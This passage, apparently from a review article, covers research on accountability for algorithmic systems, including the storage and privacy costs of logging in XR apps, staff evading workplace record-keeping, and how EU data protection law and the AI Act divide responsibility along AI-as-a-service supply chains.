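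Cloete and colleagues added Droiditor to a sample app from Google and ran it on a Samsung tablet for 60 seconds at a time, repeating each experiment 20 times. With almost everything switched on, Droiditor produced about 1.3 gigabytes of data a minute and raised energy use by about 15%, while the display ran as smoothly as before. At that rate the tablet would run out of storage in about 45 minutes, well before its battery ran out. Continuous screenshots took up far more storage, about 6.3 gigabytes a minute, and slowed the display from 60 frames a second to 48, although the researchers could not see the difference.

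Developers can reduce this overhead by recording less. Heavy compression shrank each screenshot from 1.8 megabytes to 74 kilobytes but reduced image quality, and keeping only every tenth or thirtieth frame also saved a lot of space. Cloete and colleagues conclude that developers need adjustable tools because recording everything is often impractical. That seems right, though keeping one frame in thirty may discard the frame that explains an accident.

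Privacy measures involve a similar trade-off. Droiditor can mask faces before it saves an image, but masking used about 42% more processing power when the researchers applied it to screenshots. Masking may also destroy evidence. Cloete and colleagues mention a court case about a British police force's use of face recognition, in which deleting the images of people the system had not matched made it harder to test for discrimination.

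The experiments measured the overhead of keeping records on one stationary tablet. They did not test whether the records were useful, for example whether an investigator could reconstruct an accident from them. Norval, Cloete and Singh (2023), in *Navigating the Audit Landscape*, followed the toolkit with a framework for developing auditable XR systems.

### Accountability capture

Records also change the behaviour of the people they describe. *Accountability Capture*, the group's 2025 study, starts from a 1993 theory by the computing scholar Philip Agre. Agre looked at workplaces where computers tracked what people did. He argued that before a computer could record the work, the organisation had to divide it into units the computer could register and get people to work in those units. He called this process "capture" and described five phases.

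Suppose the hypothetical council from the discussion of reviewability, whose staff accepted fraud flags within seconds, decides to log how officials review each flag.

| Phase | What happens | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The organisation studies the work and identifies its basic units | A review becomes "open the file", "give a reason" and "decide" |
| Articulation | It sets out how the units fit together | Officials must open the file and give a reason before they decide |
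| Imposition | It makes people work in that way | Managers issue instructions, and the software rejects a decision without a reason |
| Instrumentation | It installs the means of recording, and people start to adjust to them | The software logs times, and officials learn that reviews of under a minute attract questions |
| Elaboration | It stores, analyses and combines the records, and may revise the rules | Auditors compare the times with appeal results, and managers raise the minimum |

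Officials might read the files, as the council wanted. Or an official might open a file and click "accept" after 61 seconds without reading it, and the log would look the same. *Accountability Capture* gives a real example of this from office attendance. When employers began to count how often staff badged in, some workers took to "coffee badging", badging in briefly and then leaving. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours.

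Agre wrote about tracking that served an organisation's own purposes. Chappidi and her co-authors apply his theory to records kept for accountability, which often describe systems that already track people. An employer that monitors its staff with an algorithm may also have to document how the algorithm works. Staff who see the documentation can use it to challenge or avoid the monitoring.

### What practitioners reported

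To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers recruited 400 working professionals with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. After screening, they surveyed 100 who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. These 100 came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

In *Accountability Capture*, 87% of respondents said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47% said it kept some records by hand. The most common purpose, selected by 74%, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, while only 31% mentioned legal or regulatory compliance. Much of the survey is therefore about ordinary management. Bovens's model covers that too, since a manager can be a forum,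 but people might react differently to records meant for a regulator or a court.

Fifty-eight respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details or more serious about documentation. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. Some of those employees struggled with the technology, and some respondents said staff had become depressed or less active. One respondent reported that people had altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

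Self-reports like these can show that a problem exists. A single account of data altered for an audit is enough reason for designers to plan for it, even though the researchers could not check the account. The survey can't show how common such behaviour is, because 100 paid volunteers from one online platform do not represent organisations in general, and each described a whole organisation from one position within it. The figure of 23 may be too low, since successful evasion goes unnoticed, or too high as a measure of cheating, since it includes people who merely objected. The 50 favourable answers also need caution, because a developer may see an improvement where a clerk whose work is recorded would see surveillance. Without measurements from before and after, the effect of record-keeping can't be separated from the effects of other changes at the time.

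Even so, the findings matter for any proposal that relies on records, including reviewability and decision provenance. An auditor who checks only a database's current contents would miss a bulk change that staff later reversed. Observed provenance could reveal it, because the platform would have recorded both changes and their times. But it would not expose the official who waited 61 seconds, and to detect that, the auditor would need evidence the official does not control, such as the results of appeals.

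Recording work in more detail would also increase surveillance of staff, which might encourage more evasion. The researchers suggest that organisations could restrict the use of accountability records for monitoring workers, and check regularly that the records still describe the work properly. Only 18% of respondents agreed that reuse of the data was a concern for their record-keeping. Some organisations may also keep too many records. One respondent believed that the GDPR and other rules "require endless retention" of business records, but the GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

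Only 15% of respondents agreed that their organisation was failing to record something it should or would prefer to record, which the researchers take as a sign of relatively high satisfaction. The figure is weak evidence that the records are complete. People are unlikely to report a missing record that has never occurred to them, so their answers would hardly reveal unwitting opacity.

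## Legal responsibility in AI supply chains

Records help courts and regulators see what happened, but the law must still determine who is responsible. This is hard with AI as a service, where one company rents its AI from another. *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Cobbe and Singh, 2021) examines who is responsible under EU law for the personal data that customers send to these services, and whether providers are protected from liability when customers use the services illegally.

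### Controllers and processors

EU data protection law places most duties on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A data processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions, and has fewer duties. If a bakery pays a payroll company to calculate its wages, the bakery is the controller and the payroll company is the processor.

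Fischer's *Re-thinking the allocation of roles* describes the standard view of cloud computing, in which the customer is the controller and the cloud provider is a processor. Fischer would prefer regulators to treat them as joint controllers, even for storage. The standard view fits AI services even worse. A small firm that rents a language model typically accepts a non-negotiable contract, cannot inspect the model and may not know how it works. The provider chose how to train the model and decides when to change it. Although the firm is supposed to give the instructions, its only real decision may be whether to use the service.

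The processor label is least accurate when a provider uses customers' data to improve its own models, because the provider is then processing the data for its own purposes. Cobbe and Singh concluded that providers are often joint controllers with their customers for parts of the processing. For example, a provider might be a processor when it scores a CV but a controller when it keeps the CV to train its next model. Juliussen (2026) similarly finds in *The AIaaS component* that developing models on customers' data may make the provider a controller.

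Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has since taken much the same view. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* followed a government review that had recommended guidance on accountability in AI as a service. The ICO concluded in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* that a contract cannot override the facts about who controls the processing, and that developers cannot call themselves processors when they use customers' data to improve their own models, even if the customers benefit. AIA, an accountancy body, quotes the ICO as saying that joint controllership is likely in generative AI because both sides often share objectives and influence.

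### When customers break the law

The law firm Simkins explains in *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* that, under EU law, a host is not liable for illegal content it stores at a user's request if it meets certain conditions, including not knowing about the content. Cobbe and Singh argued that AI providers have no such protection from liability for their customers' illegal activity.

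That conclusion is plausible because a model produces something new by a method the provider designed, rather than only storing what a customer uploads. The Court of Justice of the EU has also made the hosting exemption harder to claim. In a judgment on online platforms, summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*, the Court treated control as separate from knowledge, so a host that plays an active role can lose the exemption without knowing about the illegal item. The case did not concern AI services, but an AI provider would probably struggle to argue that its role is passive.

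A provider that loses the exemption is liable only if a victim can show that it broke some law or duty, and the victim might have trouble finding out which provider was involved.

### From two companies to many

Cobbe and Singh mostly considered a provider and its customer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines longer supply chains and identifies four features: the companies depend on each other, the chain keeps changing, some companies operate at many stages and in many markets, and the industry is consolidating around a few providers.

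Customers usually depend on a provider more than it depends on them. A provider with a million customers barely notices losing one, but a customer's product may stop working without the provider. Faults also spread along the chain. If a face recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, so will every product built on it, and the companies selling those products may not know why.

A chain can change from one use to the next. One company's service might detect a face in a video and send the image to a second company's service for identification. If the second service finds a match, it alerts a third company's system. If the first service finds no face, the other two companies are not involved. Business relationships change more slowly. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023 that OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud exclusively, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* has since recorded OpenAI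 serving its models on Google's cloud too.

The same study offers the best evidence on consolidation. The researchers used a language model to extract relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Among companies, the best-connected 10% accounted for 80% of the recorded relationships. Cobbe and colleagues had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the main providers, but the five most connected organisations in this study are Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, with Amazon sixth. The researchers started their search from 36 model providers, which favours companies close to them, and counted relationships instead of revenue. They also report that concentration is rising, but one of their measures suggests it is falling, because the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration increased.

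### A recruitment chain

Suppose a recruitment firm in Dublin ranks job applicants for a hotel chain. The firm sends each CV to a language model and asks for a score out of 100. A model company hosts the model on servers it rents from a cloud company. The firm has signed the model company's standard contract.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it owes under data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
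| Hotel chain | The job and the people it hires | The job requirements and the final choice | A controller's duties for its own hiring |
| Recruitment firm | The applicants and how it uses the scores | The instructions, the cut-off score and the choice of model | A controller's duties, such as having lawful grounds to use the CVs and telling applicants about it |
| Model company | How it trained and tested the model, and what text customers send | The model, its updates and the terms of service | A processor's duties for scoring, and a controller's if it trains on the CVs |
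| Cloud company | How much computing the model company uses | The servers | Mainly security, as a processor further down the chain |

In March the model company releases an update that happens to mark down CVs with long career gaps, and fewer parents returning to work reach the shortlist. The recruitment firm might notice the change but can't see what caused it. The model company knows what it altered but never tested the update on CVs. The hotel chain sees only the shortlist, and a rejected applicant sees only an email from the hotel chain.

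Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain. Companies usually know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. A hotel chain that uses an AI service, for example, may have heard of the company that provides the model but probably knows nothing about the company that provides the cloud computing. This makes joint controllership awkward, because joint controllers must agree how to divide their duties and some of these companies don't know that the others exist.

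### Whether risk assessment can still work

Cobbe and colleagues argue that the accountability horizon makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible". An assessment has to cover both how a company built the system and how somebody uses it, but often nobody knows enough about both.

The recruitment firm could still test the model by taking 200 CVs, adding a two-year gap to a copy of each, and comparing the scores. This would reveal the problem without access to the training data, provided the firm repeated the test after every update. But it would not explain the cause, and it would miss any bias the firm hadn't thought to look for. The firm could not repair the model, but it could change its instructions, find another supplier or stop using the model.

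The model company may also know more than the argument assumes. Cobbe and colleagues say that large providers refine their models using customers' data and real uses. Such a provider could also notice that many customers are ranking CVs and test the model for that use, though it would not see what happened to the applicants. "Difficult" therefore seems right and "impossible" too strong, at least where the company using the model can test its outputs.

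One answer is for each company to pass on what it knows, but the information can become less accurate along the way. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines a hiring tool built from several companies' models. Its developer has to explain the tool's decisions, which here means estimating how much the result would change if a fact about the applicant changed slightly. Each company can estimate this only for its own model, so the developer has to multiply the estimates. If an extra year of experience adds 2 points to a supplier's rating, and each point of that rating adds 3 points to the final score, the extra year adds 6 points to the final score.

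Errors multiply as well. If both estimates were 10% too high, the result would be 21% too high, and with four such estimates it would be 46% too high. Real errors would partly cancel, but Hopkins and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. They also simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data. As the chains grew longer and wider, the combined explanations moved further from those a company with access to every model would have given. An applicant who followed them would have had to change more about herself to get a different result.

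Hopkins and colleagues also studied what happens when one company trains a model to meet a fairness requirement and another company then adapts it. The second company can undo that requirement, but doing so makes it harder to meet its own goals for fairness and accuracy. A recruitment firm might therefore be unable to get the model it wanted, even if it knew exactly how its supplier had trained the original.

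### Contracts and borders

Some of the obstacles are commercial. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that software companies demanded strong property rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for defects. Cobbe and colleagues argue that online services have strengthened the companies' position. A company that sold a program on a disc lost most of its control over that copy, but a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Its contract usually reserves the right to do so and disclaims liability for what happens when customers use the service.

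Many providers also send data labelling to low-paid workers in the Global South, where labour and privacy protections may be weaker. Cheap energy or lax planning rules can influence where they put data centres. EU data protection law and the AI Act apply to some companies outside the EU, but enforcing them there is difficult. Cobbe and colleagues present these arrangements as a strategy to minimise accountability. The disclaimers in providers' contracts support that reading, since they have little other purpose. Outsourcing is weaker evidence because lower wages alone could explain it.

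### Possible remedies

Cobbe and colleagues mention several ways to extend the accountability horizon but offer no detailed plan. Companies could trace data flows, as proposed in work on decision provenance. Providers could ask new customers who they are and what they intend to do, as banks must. Cobbe and Singh had raised this idea in 2021. Providers could also monitor their services for misuse.

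Checks on customers might have prompted the model company to test its update on CVs. But a customer can lie or change its plans, and the model company would still not know about the hotel chain unless the recruitment firm mentioned it. Monitoring also covers only direct customers, and it would mean more scrutiny of applicants' CVs by a company they have never dealt with. EU law also gives people the right to learn who has received their personal data. If the controller does not know, it can name only categories of recipients, which is much less helpful.

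Tracing reaches further, but records have to suit the forum that will use them. A company near the start of a supply chain may not know which forum that will be.

### What the AI Act changed

Cobbe and colleagues objected that, under the draft EU AI Act, a customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended could become legally responsible for the whole system, including its training and testing. They argued that the customer would be unable to comply, while the company that had built the system would have no obligations. They expected some customers to pretend to comply, because the draft relied heavily on self-assessment by companies.

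The adopted Act spreads the duties more widely. It treats software that filters or ranks job applicants as high-risk, so most of its rules would apply to the Dublin firm.

| Role in the Act | Who has it in the example | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model company | Document the model and tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do | 2 August 2025 for new models |
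| Provider of a high-risk system | Recruitment firm, which built the ranking tool | Manage risks, test and document the system, and check that it complies | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Recruitment firm, which also uses the tool | Follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the system and inform applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Supplier of a component | Model company, and perhaps the cloud company | Agree in writing what information, access and help the system's provider will get | 2 December 2027 |

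The duties for high-risk recruitment systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay, with only one standard published by then. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The documentation and logging duties that resemble reviewability therefore do not yet bind high-risk systems.

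The rules on general-purpose models address the complaint that the company behind the technology would have no duties, but only providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The model company in the example might have to describe its model's limitations without ever testing it on job applications.

The criticism of downstream responsibility still largely holds. The recruitment firm must answer for a system whose most important part it can't inspect. It could take on the same duties just by ranking CVs with a general chatbot, because a company becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the chatbot's original provider to help in such cases, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do in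 its standard terms.

Written agreements between suppliers and providers are meant to fill the gap. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* reports that, in negotiations over the amendment, EU parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, now lists AI models among the things these agreements must cover. This should help the recruitment firm, but a small customer has little power to negotiate and might have to accept whatever terms the model company already offers.

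Self-assessment also remains the rule for recruitment systems. The Act still sorts companies into fixed roles, but *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that real chains are often far more complex and changeable. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes dividing companies more finely into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. These categories would describe the companies better, although the recruitment firm could still fall into two of them.

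### Reception

In June 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited the 2023 paper in an explainer for policymakers, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023). Brown wants regulators to make companies pass critical information along the chain. He also stresses that information needs to travel back to suppliers, so that a small business that finds a fault can report it to the supplier who can fix it. His comparison of AI with electronics is a warning against relying on voluntary disclosure, since Brazilian police found that illegally mined gold may have ended up in phones and tablets despite suppliers' codes of conduct and audits.

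A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, praises the paper for showing that there may be no single company to hold responsible. The reviewer warns that rules aimed at the largest providers could help them build "regulatory moats", because they can afford compliance that would ruin a smaller competitor. Cobbe and colleagues call for particular attention to those providers but do not really address this risk. Duties that increase with a provider's size would reduce the risk.

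The reviewer also points out that the law already has ways to handle shared responsibility. Under joint and several liability, for example, a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who must then divide the cost among themselves. EU data protection law applies a version of this rule to controllers and processors responsible for the same damage. The rejected applicant would not have to work out each company's share, but she would still have to identify one responsible company and prove her case. This is a good answer to part of the problem, and the 2023 paper says little about it.

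In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) draw on both Cambridge papers to discuss AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and can act without human approval. An agent can bring in other AI systems while it works, so the business that deployed it may not know in advance who will be in the supply chain. Reed and colleagues would keep the business using the agent primarily responsible, but also give developers and other suppliers duties based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Regulators would find these duties hard to apply without knowing what each company had contributed.

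The work's influence on policy is less clear. The University of Cambridge's *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* (2023) states that policymakers were using the 2023 paper to understand AI's effects on regulation, but names no policymaker or policy document. The clearest support for this statement is Brown's explainer, which is advice to policymakers from an independent institute. The ICO's position on controllers closely matches the 2021 paper, but the regulator could have reached it without the paper, because the Court of Justice had already held that the facts outweigh the contract.
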